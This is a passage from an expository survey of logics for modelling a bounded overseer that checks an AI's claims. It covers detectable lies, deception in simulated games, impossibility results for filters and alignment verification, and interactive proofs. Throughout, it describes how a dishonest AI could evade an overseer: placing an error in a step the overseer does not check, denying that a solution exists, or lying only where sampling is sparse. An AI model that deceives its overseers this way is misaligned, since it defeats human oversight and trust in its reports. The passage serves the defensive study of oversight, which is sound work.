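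A model could instead allow the overseer a fixed number of steps of any kind. Solaki objects that nothing would then explain why a conclusion n steps away is within reach and one n + 1 steps away is not. If each kind of step uses up a set amount of the overseer's resources, the limit falls where those resources run out. The modeller still has to specify how much each kind of step uses and how much the overseer has, but an experiment could estimate both.

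This logic models memory less convincingly than time. Capacity in it only falls, which suits time, but a person can free some memory for the next step by writing down a conclusion.

Our overseer fits the logic easily. It has a capacity of 10 units and one rule, "apply f to a number on the list and compare", which uses 1 unit. If some steps needed more units than others, a dishonest AI could also put its error in a step that needs 11, which the overseer could not check even if it knew where to look.

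Costs can also apply to questions instead of inferences. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) describes perfect reasoners who buy answers from a reliable source. In its example, two countries could settle some fact about the universe by building a telescope. The first has 15 units of money and could build it for 30, and the second has 10 and could build it for 20. Neither can afford it alone, but they can build it in the second country and pay 10 each. This logic would suit an overseer who has to pay for laboratory tests of an AI's claims, but it does not suit the 1,024-step calculation, because a perfect reasoner would know the result without buying anything.

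### Layers of reasoning about other minds

An overseer sometimes has to think about what the AI knows. For example, let p be the statement that the overseer always checks the first ten steps. "The AI knows p" has one layer of knowledge, and "the overseer knows that the AI knows p" has two. The number of layers is the statement's modal depth.

*Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) assigns each agent a whole-number depth. An agent explicitly knows φ exactly when it implicitly knows φ and the agent's depth is at least the modal depth of φ. This works like an awareness set that contains every statement up to the agent's depth. An overseer of depth 0 can know p, but it cannot know that the AI knows p, however strong the evidence.

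The logic also has depth atoms. Eₐᵈ means agent a has depth exactly d, and Pₐᵈ means its depth is at least d. Agents can therefore know, or be unsure of, one another's depth and even their own.

A depth limit restricts only reasoning about knowledge. The statement that the calculation gives c doesn't mention anyone's knowledge, so its modal depth is 0. Even an overseer of depth 0 would therefore know it at once. To describe our overseer, a modeller would have to combine a depth limit with a limit on calculation.

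A listener needs a depth of at least d to take in an announcement of modal depth d, and taking it in reduces the listener's depth by d. A shallower listener misses the announcement and keeps its depth. Arthaud and Rinard represent this by making two copies of each world where the announcement is true, one in which someone made the announcement and one in which nobody did. Only listeners who took it in can tell the copies apart.

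They apply the logic to the muddy children puzzle. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own, and their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy. Cal says that he doesn't know that he is muddy, and then Ben says the same about himself. Ann can now work out that she is muddy:

1. If Ann and Ben were both clean, Cal would have seen two clean foreheads and known that he was the muddy one. He didn't know, so Ann or Ben is muddy.
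2. If Ann were clean, Ben would have seen this and concluded from Cal's remark that he himself was muddy. He didn't know, so Ann is muddy.

Each remark has modal depth 1, so Ann needs a depth of 2 to process both. Processing them reduces her depth to 0, which is just enough to know a plain fact such as "I am muddy". Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least k − 1 and know that it does. They also give a condition that guarantees success, which for three children is that Ann knows her depth is at least 2 and knows that Ben knows his is at least 1.

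Ben's depth matters because Ann relies on his reasoning. If his depth were 0, he would miss the point of Cal's remark and say "I don't know" regardless of whether Ann was muddy, so she would learn nothing from his answer. An overseer should be equally cautious when a second reviewer reports finding no problem, because that report is evidence only if the overseer knows that the reviewer could have followed the argument.

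Arthaud and Rinard also tried two simpler rules for announcements, and each had a fault. Under one rule, every announcement lowers everybody's depth, whether or not they can follow it, which can cause what they call amnesia. Suppose Ann has depth 2, Ben 1 and Cal 0. After the two remarks, Cal's depth is −2, and he no longer knows anything, not even that a muddy forehead is muddy.

The other rule changes only the depth and knowledge of listeners who can follow the announcement. Suppose someone announces that Ben knows that Cal doesn't know he is muddy. This has modal depth 2, so Ann can follow it but Ben cannot. Ann works out that she is muddy. Under this rule, Ben then knows that she knows, even though he could not follow the announcement she learned it from, a fault called knowledge leakage.

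Either fault would distort a model of oversight. With amnesia, an AI could erase everything an overseer knew by giving it one explanation that was too deep. With leakage, the overseer would learn from explanations it could not follow. Arthaud and Rinard's own rule avoids both faults, but it copies worlds, so the model can grow exponentially with the number of announcements.

### Noticing a deception without understanding it

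An overseer may also face an AI that reasons more deeply than it does. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation in simulated games. It starts from the IPOMDP, a standard model of agents who plan while unsure of one another's beliefs. In this model, an agent that reasons at level k assumes that the other player reasons at level k − 1. It therefore cannot represent an opponent that reasons more deeply, even though such an opponent can predict it.

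The main experiment used 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 10%. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if not, both get nothing. The level-0 receiver expected one of three simple senders. One made random offers, and the other two were self-interested, with thresholds of 10% and 50% for the share they wanted to keep. The receiver turned down low offers from a self-interested sender to get better ones, but accepted any offer from a random sender because refusing would not improve later offers.

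A sender of level 1 exploited this by pretending to be a random sender. It opened with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cut its offers sharply. The receiver never detected the deception, because a random sender is as likely to make one sequence of offers as any other. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its threshold.

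Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver two checks, which they call the ℵ-mechanism (aleph). The receiver simulated the offers that each kind of sender it knew about might make and compared them with the real ones. One check used gzip, a file-compression program, because a sequence with many repeated offers should compress more than a random one. The other compared the receiver's total earnings with the range it would expect. If no known kind of sender passed both checks, the receiver rejected every offer from then on. Doing so hurt both players but made deception risky.

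The receiver never worked out what the deceiver was doing, but it still did better. The deceiver knew how the checks worked, so it varied its offers and gave more away to avoid setting them off. In the runs that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But the deceiver remained deceptive, keeping up the pretence for as long as this was profitable and then making offers that set off the checks.

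They found a similar effect in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. One player bluffed against an opponent who reasoned deeply enough to see through the bluff and exploit it. With the mechanism, the bluffer noticed that the opponent's moves were unusual and switched to the strategy with the best worst case, and both players ended with nothing.

Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and the results depended heavily on how strict the checks were. Strict settings led the receiver to reject senders who really were random, which cost it money, while lenient settings gave the deceiver more opportunity to deceive. No combination was best against every sender, and some cut the receiver's earnings against a deceiver by more than half compared with having no mechanism.

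This kind of check would not help with our example, because a list with one wrong step out of 1,024 looks just like an honest list, and the overseer has no earlier reports to compare it with. The check is more promising for an AI that reports often and gains a little from each distortion, since the distortions may add up to a visible pattern. Alon and colleagues suggest applying a similar mechanism to the output of language models, but they did not test this.

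### Choosing and calibrating a limit

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) is an early attempt to limit what a person supervising a machine can work out. It builds up the operator's knowledge in three tiers. The lowest is what the display shows. The paper calls this explicit knowledge, a narrower meaning than the one used here. The second tier is the conclusions the operator draws automatically, such as which of two numbers is larger. The highest is what the operator can conclude in a single round of deductions, using a fixed set of deductions they have learned. A driver who sees a speed of 40 on the speedometer and a limit of 25 on a sign notices at once that 40 is more than 25, and deduces that a speeding ticket is possible.

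They allow only one round because operators have to act quickly, so conclusions from that round cannot feed into further deductions. This limits the length of a chain of reasoning but not the number of separate deductions. Suppose the AI's whole list is displayed and the overseer has learned one deduction for each step. The overseer could check all 1,024 steps in a single round, but it could not work out x₂ from x₀ by itself, because that takes two rounds. To describe our overseer, the modeller would have to limit it to ten of these deductions.

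Moses and Shamo call an operator's knowledge sound if everything the operator concludes is true. They call it adequate if it is sound and the operator also recognises every unacceptable state of the system when it occurs.

The test case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The display still showed that the machine was ready, so the operator started the treatment. The operator's knowledge was not sound, because the machine was not ready to give the corrected dose. It was also not adequate, because the operator did not realise anything was wrong.

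Even a logically omniscient operator would not have prevented these accidents, because the display looked the same whether or not the machine had registered the correction. Moses and Shamo prove that, in a sound model, bounded knowledge implies implicit knowledge. So if an overseer lacks even implicit knowledge of a fault, changing the limit on its reasoning cannot help, and it needs more information. Their remedy was a display that shows whether the machine has processed the new data. Our overseer has the opposite problem, since it can make too few checks.

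The modeller has to measure the limit in units of whatever the overseer runs out of. For a human overseer, the modeller might time the person on tasks that need known inferences, use some of the tasks to estimate how much each inference uses up and how much the person has in total, and then predict how they do on the rest. The tests should use realistic deadlines, since people may manage less under pressure.

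If people miss errors that the model predicts they will catch, the limit is too generous. If they catch errors that the model predicts they will miss, the limit is too strict. The first mistake is more dangerous because it makes oversight look safer than it is. Finding both mistakes together suggests that the limit is measured in the wrong unit. For example, if people can follow three uses of modus ponens but fail at one use of modus tollens, no limit on the number of steps will fit them, but a limit that weights the two rules differently might.

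None of these works calibrates a limit for a language model acting as overseer. A cap on how much text the model may write is easy to enforce, but it does not determine how many correct checks the model makes within that cap. Psychologists' measurements of mental effort in people may not apply to language models. The modeller would have to measure each language model separately, and again after each update.

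One way to set the limit is to plant a single error at a random place in calculations of different lengths. An overseer that makes ten reliable checks, chosen at random, should catch half of the errors in 20-step calculations, a quarter in 40-step ones and a tenth in 100-step ones. If it catches half of the errors in the 40-step calculations, its limit is closer to twenty checks. If it misses errors even in calculations of ten steps or fewer, it is making mistakes in the checks themselves, and a model that limits only the number of checks will overestimate its ability.

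## Writing down a lie and finding whether the overseer can catch it alone

An overseer with a known limit will catch some false claims and miss others. To predict which, we need a definition of a lie and a test for whether a given overseer can detect one.

### What makes a statement a lie

*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) checks logicians' definitions against the conditions that most philosophers accept. Its running example is an estate agent showing a customer round a flat. To lie, the agent must make a statement to someone, believe that it is false, and intend the hearer to believe it. The lie need not succeed. If the customer is a carpenter who sees straight away that the parquet is poorer than the agent claims, the agent has still lied. Whether the statement is actually true doesn't matter either, so an agent who mistakenly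 believes that the owner has just renovated the flat can say so without lying.

Only one of the modal-logic definitions of lying in the review met every condition. It comes from the computer scientist Chiaki Sakama and colleagues. For a speaker i and a hearer j, it reads:

Cᵢⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp

In words, i tells j that p, i believes that p is false, and i intends j to believe p.

Deceiving requires success but no statement. An agent who started last week can deceive a customer just by dressing like an expert. O'Neill's definition of deception replaces the statement with the hearer's false belief:

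IᵢBⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ Bⱼp

Heidenreich objects that this leaves out the evidence. The formula would hold even if the agent had done nothing and a friend had convinced the customer. No definition of deception in the review met every condition.

An agent withholds information by keeping quiet about noisy neighbours so that the customer will think the flat is peaceful. An agent who praises the flat's reputation among past tenants without knowing anything about them believes neither that the claim is true nor that it is false. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, and some logicians call it bluffing. An AI would be bluffing if it copied the number for step 700 from an old file without knowing whether it still applied.

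These definitions depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and our overseer can see neither. If it checks step 700, it finds the same wrong number whether the AI lied, bluffed or made a mistake. An AI that reports the correct result c while believing it is d has lied, but checking the calculation would not reveal the lie. We therefore call a false claim a detectable lie if the overseer's own procedure, within its limit, marks it as false, whatever the AI believed.

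### A lie as a change in the hearer's beliefs

In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2013) treats a lie as an event that changes what the hearer believes, leaving intention aside. The speaker believes that p is false both before and after the lie. If the lie works, the hearer comes to believe that p is true and that the speaker was sincere.

Suppose there is no dog in the yard that the overseer cannot see. The overseer considers two worlds possible, one with a dog and one without. The AI, which can see the yard, says there is a dog. If the overseer trusts the AI, it rules out the world without a dog, which is the actual world.

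Logicians usually model a true announcement by deleting every world where it is false. Doing the same for a lie would delete the actual world. The solution is to keep every world in the model but remove the one without a dog from those the overseer considers possible.

A hearer who already believes the opposite of a lie can respond in three ways, and van Ditmarsch gives a logic for each. A credulous hearer accepts the lie and ends up with contradictory beliefs, while a sceptical hearer rejects it. A third kind of hearer ranks worlds by plausibility, so it can give up the old belief and accept the lie without contradiction.

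Sometimes a hearer can detect a lie by reasoning alone. Suppose Anne and Bill each receive a whole number, 0 or higher, and know that their numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne falsely says, "I know your number." Bill can work out that she has 2 or 4 and that neither would tell her his number, so he does not believe her. Anne could not have been sure that the lie would fail, because Bill might have had 1. He would then have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

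Bill's reasoning takes no effort in this logic, however many steps it has. Van Ditmarsch lists this as a limitation, writing that "bounded rationality is not modelled", and notes that real agents need computation to check whether new information is reliable.

That omission matters for the 1,024-step calculation. A hearer in this logic is logically omniscient, so it already believes that the result is c. A sceptical hearer would reject every false result, and a credulous one would end up with contradictory beliefs. Neither resembles our overseer, so we need to model explicit knowledge to handle lies about calculations.

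### A test borrowed from code-breaking

Let φ be a false claim. We can ask two things about it:

- Is it refutable in principle? It is if K¬φ holds, meaning that φ is false in every world that fits the overseer's information.
- Is it detectable? It is if X¬φ holds, meaning that the overseer's knowledge algorithm returns "Yes" when the overseer asks whether φ is false.

If the algorithm is sound, every detectable lie is also refutable in principle. A lie can be undetectable for two reasons. If K¬φ fails, the overseer lacks information, and faster computers will not help. If K¬φ holds but X¬φ does not, the overseer has the information but cannot use it, so it needs more time, a better method or help from a prover.

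The method comes from computer security. Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, use it to find out what an eavesdropper can learn from intercepted messages. An eavesdropper can have implicit knowledge without the key, as in Pucella's example of the encrypted key, so implicit knowledge is not useful for defining secrecy. Halpern and Pucella instead count a message as secret if the eavesdropper does not explicitly know that it has the message.

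The standard attacker in this field is the Dolev-Yao adversary. It can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it already has, but it cannot break the encryption. Halpern and Pucella model this attacker as a knowledge algorithm that returns "Yes" if the attacker can extract the secret by these means and "?" otherwise. To study a stronger attacker, they change the algorithm and leave the rest of the logic alone.

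Halpern and Pucella give the example of a deliberately silly protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends out her own secret key one bit at a time. Anyone who intercepts all the bits has the key, but the Dolev-Yao adversary never recognizes that it has the key, because no single message contains it. Giving the adversary a general ability to join bits together would make it far too strong. Once it had seen a 0 and a 1, it could build every possible key and decrypt everything. Halpern and Pucella instead add a rule that reflects knowledge of this protocol, which returns "Yes" if the recorded bits make up the whole key.

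Another of their attackers guesses passwords. In a simple login protocol, a server sends the user a number, and the user returns it encrypted with their password. An eavesdropper who records both messages can encrypt the number with one guess after another until the result matches the user's reply. The Dolev-Yao adversary cannot do this because it never guesses.

Halpern and Pucella wrote about attackers, so their method has to be adapted for oversight. The overseer takes the eavesdropper's place, the AI's reports and logs replace the intercepted messages, and the secret is the fact that the claim is false. We want the algorithm to return "Yes", whereas the designer of a security protocol wants it to return "?". It is therefore safer for anyone relying on an overseer to underestimate the overseer's abilities, while a protocol designer should overestimate the attacker's.

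An overseer can face a version of Duck-Duck-Goose. Suppose an AI claims that it never read a certain password, but its activity log shows twelve requests that each fetched one character of it. The overseer searches the log for the whole password and finds nothing. It implicitly knows that the claim is false, because the AI read all twelve characters in every world that fits the log. But its algorithm will return "?" until someone adds a rule for joining characters from separate requests.

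The method can also handle a whole class of attackers, such as all polynomial-time algorithms. The modeller includes the possible runs of the protocol against each algorithm in the class. In oversight, we can show that a particular overseer can detect a lie by examining only its own algorithm, but to show that no efficient overseer could detect it, we must rule out every efficient algorithm.

### When the checks are random

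Our overseer picks its ten steps at random, so the same algorithm might find the error on one run and miss it on the next. This creates a difficulty for X, because it is unclear whether the overseer explicitly knows that the list is wrong.

In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) solve this by treating the algorithm's random choices as an extra input. If the algorithm tosses coins, for example, we can write down the outcomes before it starts, and it will always return the same answer for the same sequence of outcomes. The probability that the agent explicitly knows φ is the total probability of the sequences that lead to "Yes".

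In our example, each sequence of outcomes selects ten steps. In every sequence that selects step 700, the overseer explicitly knows that the list is wrong. Those sequences have a total probability of 10/1,024, so the lie is refutable in principle, but the overseer has just under a 1% chance of detecting it.

When our overseer finds a wrong step, it has proof that the list is wrong. Many randomized algorithms, however, sometimes give wrong answers, and Halpern and Pucella point out that a "Yes" from one of these is only evidence. Even if the algorithm is very reliable, the probability of φ after a "Yes" also depends on its probability beforehand.

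Suppose a monitoring program flags 99% of false claims but also 1% of true ones, and that one claim in 1,000 is false. Out of 100,000 claims, it would flag 99 of the 100 false ones and 999 of the 99,900 true ones. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct, so a flagged claim should be checked further before it is judged false.

### Four false claims

The table applies the test to four lies. In the second, N is about 617 digits long and is the product of two primes, one of which ends in 7.

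| The AI's false claim | Refutable in principle? | Detectable by the overseer alone? |
|---|---|---|
| "1591 = 31 × 51" | Yes | Yes |
| "No prime factor of N ends in 7" | Yes | No, with known methods on ordinary computers |
| "All 1,024 steps are correct" | Yes | With a probability of about 1% |
| "I contacted no outside server last week", when nobody kept logs | No | No |

If an AI falsely claims that some number other than 1581 equals 31 × 51, the overseer can catch the lie by multiplying the two factors. It needs no other information from the AI. The same check works for much longer numbers, because computers can multiply two 300-digit numbers almost instantly.

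The AI could falsely claim that no solution exists. If it said that no prime factor of 1591 ends in 7, the overseer could try small primes until it found 37. The same search is hopeless for N. The overseer could refute the claim with one division if it had the factor of N that ends in 7, but the AI has given it nothing to check, so it would have to find that factor itself. An AI that wants to hide a solution is therefore less likely to be caught if it denies that one exists than if it invents a false one.

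When one step in 1,024 is wrong, the overseer knows how to find the error but lacks the time to check every step. If 103 such overseers divided the list, they could check every step and would be certain to find the error. Dividing the work would not help an overseer who has to factor N, because the search is too large for any realistic number of helpers.

An AI might falsely claim that it never connected to an outside server, when nobody observed the connection. The overseer's information is consistent with the connection having happened or not, so no amount of reasoning from that information can show that the claim is false. The overseer needs a new source of information, such as the other server's records.

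Whether a false claim about what an AI *would* do is refutable in principle depends on what information the overseer has. Suppose an AI falsely says that it would refuse a certain request, which nobody has ever made. An overseer who has only transcripts of earlier conversations cannot refute this even in principle. If the overseer has a complete copy of the AI and its settings, and the AI always gives the same response to the same input, that information determines the response. The lie is then refutable in principle, and the overseer can detect it by running the copy on that request. If the AI falsely claims that it would refuse every harmful request, the lie is still refutable in principle with the copy, but there are too many requests to try them all.

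The test covers only claims an overseer can show to be false. An overseer may notice that something is wrong without being able to refute any particular claim, as the receiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game did.

### "Cannot compute" has a date

Halpern and Pucella illustrate an attacker's computational limits with an attacker that cannot factor large numbers. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this limit because its public keys contain the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find those primes can break the encryption. Researchers test the limit by trying to factor a published set of challenge numbers.

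From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record rose to 862 bits on 3 September and to 896 bits on 19 September. An Anthropic researcher set the second record using the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors.

In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

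Suppose that at the start of September an AI had made a false claim about the factors of the 896-bit number, like the one about N. The claim could already be refuted in principle, because the number determines its factors, but nobody had publicly shown that they could find them. By 19 September someone had. Once the factors are public, anyone can refute the claim with a single division, so X changed over this period even though K stayed the same.

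Anyone who calls a lie "undetectable" should therefore state the size of the problem, the date and the overseer's computing power. A proof that no polynomial-time method can factor large numbers would not go out of date in this way, but nobody has found such a proof, which would also show that P ≠ NP.

### Limits on unaided checking

Several papers prove that an overseer working alone must sometimes fail. Most of these are worst-case results, which show that some system defeats the overseer but not that a typical one does.

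#### Filters that run faster than the AI

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) studies filters, which are programs that screen the prompts going into a language model or the answers coming out. A filter normally has to take less computing power to run than the model, since otherwise one might as well use that power to build a trustworthy model.

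If certain problems cannot be solved without a minimum amount of computation, as cryptographers commonly assume, then there are provably language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter could recognise the harmful prompts given enough time, but not within its time limit.

Their theorem about answers applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. For any language model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that all the second model's answers count as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. Neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the standard of harm, so the filter may lack information as well as time.

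Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses which look artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a good reason to worry about an AI that someone has deliberately built to get past a filter, but it is less relevant to an AI that misreports a result.

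They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems support only the narrower claim that no single recipe can produce a working filter for every model, so a filter could still work well for a particular model. The theorems also concern harm rather than falsehood. Since a harmful answer can be true, applying them to lies requires a further inference.

#### Tests that the AI can predict

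*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers an overseer who tests an AI repeatedly as it modifies itself. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but at each stage the overseer sees how the AI behaves on only a finite set of them, called the observation window. The overseer approves the AI whenever all its behaviour in the window is correct.

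For any such overseer, there is a sequence of AIs that passes every test but is unsafe at every stage. Because the window for each stage is fixed in advance, we can prove this by defining, for each stage, an AI that behaves correctly on every input in the window and incorrectly on every other input.

An overseer who always checks the first ten steps of our calculation has the same weakness. But the theorem does not cover tests chosen at random. The AI in its proof misbehaves on every input outside the window, so a single random test outside the window would expose it. Gumbau Mezquita also proves a version in which the window never changes and the AI misbehaves on only one input. Random tests would be much less likely to catch that AI, just as ten random checks usually miss step 700.

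The paper also argues that any overseer weaker than the AI it audits is "provably evadable", meaning that some possible AI could evade it. The theorem does not establish whether the AI under test does so.

#### Outputs too complex to certify

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Hasan (2026) uses this measure in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* to look for a limit on formal proofs that an AI has complied with a policy.

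The string x records an input, the AI's output and the policy. Hasan assumes a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. The theorem is that, for every large enough n, this system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

To see why, suppose that it could. We could then write a program that goes through all the proofs, stops at the first one that proves such a statement, and prints the x it mentions. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain n, which takes about log n bits, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. But it prints x, so x has complexity below n, which contradicts the statement that the system proved.

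Hasan concludes that no fixed formal system can certify every compliant output above a certain complexity, but this does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving that an output is both compliant and complex, and the difficulty is proving the complexity. If a policy allows everything, for example, a one-line proof shows that any string complies, however complex it is.

In our calculation, if x₀ is a random number with a million digits, the AI's list is very complex, but applying f 1,024 times is enough to prove that every step is correct. An overseer never needs to prove that the list is complex, so the theorem does not limit what it can check.

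The mistaken conclusion would also undermine Hasan's proposed remedy, in which the AI attaches a proof of compliance to each output. If the formal system could not certify an output, it would contain no such proof to attach.

#### Rare cases that sampling misses

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models humans and AIs who exchange messages until they roughly agree on how well an AI is meeting various objectives. Agents with limited computing power estimate one another's expectations by sampling.

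Let ν measure how far apart two agents' initial probabilities are. Nayebi proves that for any protocol of this kind, there are two agents who differ by at least ν and require the protocol to draw a number of samples proportional to 1/ν before the first message. If the agents differ only about one very rare situation, ν is tiny and the number of samples is very large. In the most extreme construction, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of possible situations.

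This is again a worst-case result, about a pair of agents constructed to make sampling hard. Nayebi concludes more broadly that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by exploiting flaws in how people measure its performance, is "globally inevitable". The result shows that sampling can leave rare situations unexamined, but not that every AI will exploit them.

Rare lies are also hard to find with ordinary spot checks. Suppose an AI lies in one conversation in a million, and the overseer reads conversations at random and recognises any lie it reads. The overseer would have to read a million conversations for a 63% chance of finding a lie, and about three million for a 95% chance. If the AI lied in one conversation in a hundred, reading 300 would be enough for a 95% chance.

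Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of sampling everything evenly. Suppose the AI lies only when it reports the results of its own safety tests, these reports make up one conversation in a thousand, and one report in a thousand contains a lie. An overseer who reads only the reports needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a lie, compared with about 3 million conversations if it samples evenly. This reduction depends on choosing the right conversations, and it disappears if the AI learns which ones the overseer reads and lies in the others.

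## Adding an AI that must prove its claim

An overseer working alone cannot refute the false claim that no prime factor of the 617-digit number N ends in 7. But it can demand that the AI list all the prime factors of N. The overseer then checks that the listed numbers multiply to N and runs a fast test on each to check that it is prime. Every number has exactly one set of prime factors, so any list that passes both checks includes the factor ending in 7, which shows that the claim is false.

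If the AI gives no list, the overseer can decline to accept the claim but still cannot mark it as false. An overseer who accepts nothing without proof is safe from lies of this kind, but also declines true claims that the AI cannot prove. The policy is therefore useful only if AIs can prove a wide range of claims to a weak overseer.

### Certificates and machine-checked proofs

The list of prime factors is a certificate, a piece of text that lets someone confirm a claim quickly. A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate if its author writes it as code that a program such as Lean can check step by step. Few people would read the 17.4 million lines in the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an overseer can use a proof checker to verify the steps. The overseer then has to trust the checker, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

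The checker establishes that the code proves the formal statement, but people must still confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all zeros of a particular function (the inputs at which its value is 0) have real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the code defined the function wrongly, so that it had no other zeros, the formal statement would be trivially true and the checker would accept a proof of it. Someone therefore has to read the statement, its definitions and any assumptions the proof adds. This is much less work than reading the proof, but it takes expertise.

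In our example, the AI's list of 1,024 steps is also a certificate, but checking it takes as long as doing the calculation. The overseer needs a way to check a claim without reading the whole proof.

### Questioning the prover

In an interactive proof, the overseer asks questions that the prover could not have predicted. *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it* (Wang, 2020) describes a colour-blind person whose friend claims that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. No certificate would help, because the colour-blind person cannot see the difference even when someone points it out.

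In the usual solution, the colour-blind person, who plays the overseer, holds one ball in each hand and puts both hands behind their back. They secretly toss a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, then show them again and ask the friend whether they swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and will be right half the time.

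A liar therefore passes one round with probability 1/2, two rounds with probability 1/4, and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The coin tosses must stay secret, since a friend who could see them would pass every round.

This protocol has the two properties that define an interactive proof:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
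- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does.

The formal definition Wang uses requires the verifier to run in polynomial time on average and to make each kind of mistake with probability at most 1/nᶜ for every constant c, where n is the length of the claim. For c = 2 and a claim of 1,000 symbols, this limit is one in a million.

This is the probability that a false claim passes. As with the monitoring program's flags, the probability that a claim that passed is false also depends on how often the AI lies.

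A liar survives ten rounds of the ball protocol with probability 1/1,024, while an AI's list with one wrong step survives ten checks with probability 1,014/1,024. The rounds are far more effective because each one tests the whole claim rather than a single step.

Interactive proofs for calculations achieve something similar with polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Suppose all the numbers on the AI's list are smaller than some prime p close to a billion, and we do arithmetic with remainders after dividing by p. Exactly one polynomial of degree 1,023 or less equals the first number on the list at x = 1, the second at x = 2, and so on. Two different polynomials of degree 1,023 or less have the same value at no more than 1,023 points. If the AI changes a single number, its polynomial therefore differs from the correct one almost everywhere, and comparing the two at one random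 point would miss the change only about once in a million tries.

The overseer does not have the correct polynomial to compare against, so the protocols use several rounds of questions to reduce the claim about the whole calculation to one small enough for the overseer to check.

Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs can cover every problem in PSPACE, including who can force a win in a long game. His result allows the prover unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points to this result and to later work on doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the prover. Related protocols are already widely used to check ordinary computations, though for a computation as short as 1,024 steps their extra work would probably outweigh the saving.

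### The axioms of a logic of interactive proofs

Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in *A logic of interactive proofs*, put these guarantees into a logic with two agents, a prover p and a verifier v. It builds on justification logic, in which t:φ means that t is a reason for φ. Here t:ₚα means that the prover knows α for reason t, and Kᵥα means that the verifier implicitly knows α. (Lehnherr and colleagues write a box instead of K.)

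Justification logic could already represent certificates. Yavorskaya's system, which Lehnherr and colleagues describe, has an operation for checking another agent's evidence. If t is the prover's reason for α, then checking t gives the verifier a reason to accept that t is the prover's reason for α.

The new logic keeps all the tautologies of propositional logic and adds eight axioms about knowledge and reasons, which hold for both agents. In the table, a stands for either agent.

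| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Kₐ(A ⇒ B) ⇒ (KₐA ⇒ KₐB) | An agent that knows A, and knows that A implies B, knows B. |
| KₐA ⇒ A | Whatever an agent knows is true. |
| KₐA ⇒ KₐKₐA | An agent that knows A knows that it knows A. |
| s:ₐ(A ⇒ B) ⇒ (t:ₐA ⇒ (s·t):ₐB) | A reason for "A implies B" and a reason for A combine into a reason for B. |
| (s:ₐA ∨ t:ₐA) ⇒ (s+t):ₐA | Two reasons taken together support anything that either one supports. |
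| t:ₐA ⇒ A | Anything an agent has a reason for is true. |
| t:ₐA ⇒ !t:ₐ(t:ₐA) | If t is a reason for A, checking t gives the agent a reason to accept that it is. |
| t:ₐA ⇒ KₐA | An agent that has a reason for A knows A. |

Eight more axioms cover probability. The first six say, in words:

- Every probability is at least 0.
- A probability that is at most s is below any number larger than s.
- A probability below s is at most s.
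- If A and B are certain to be both true or both false, they have the same probability.
- A has probability at most s exactly when not-A has probability at least 1 − s.
- If A and B certainly cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, up to a maximum of 1.

The other two define "approximately r" as at least every fraction below r and at most every fraction above it.

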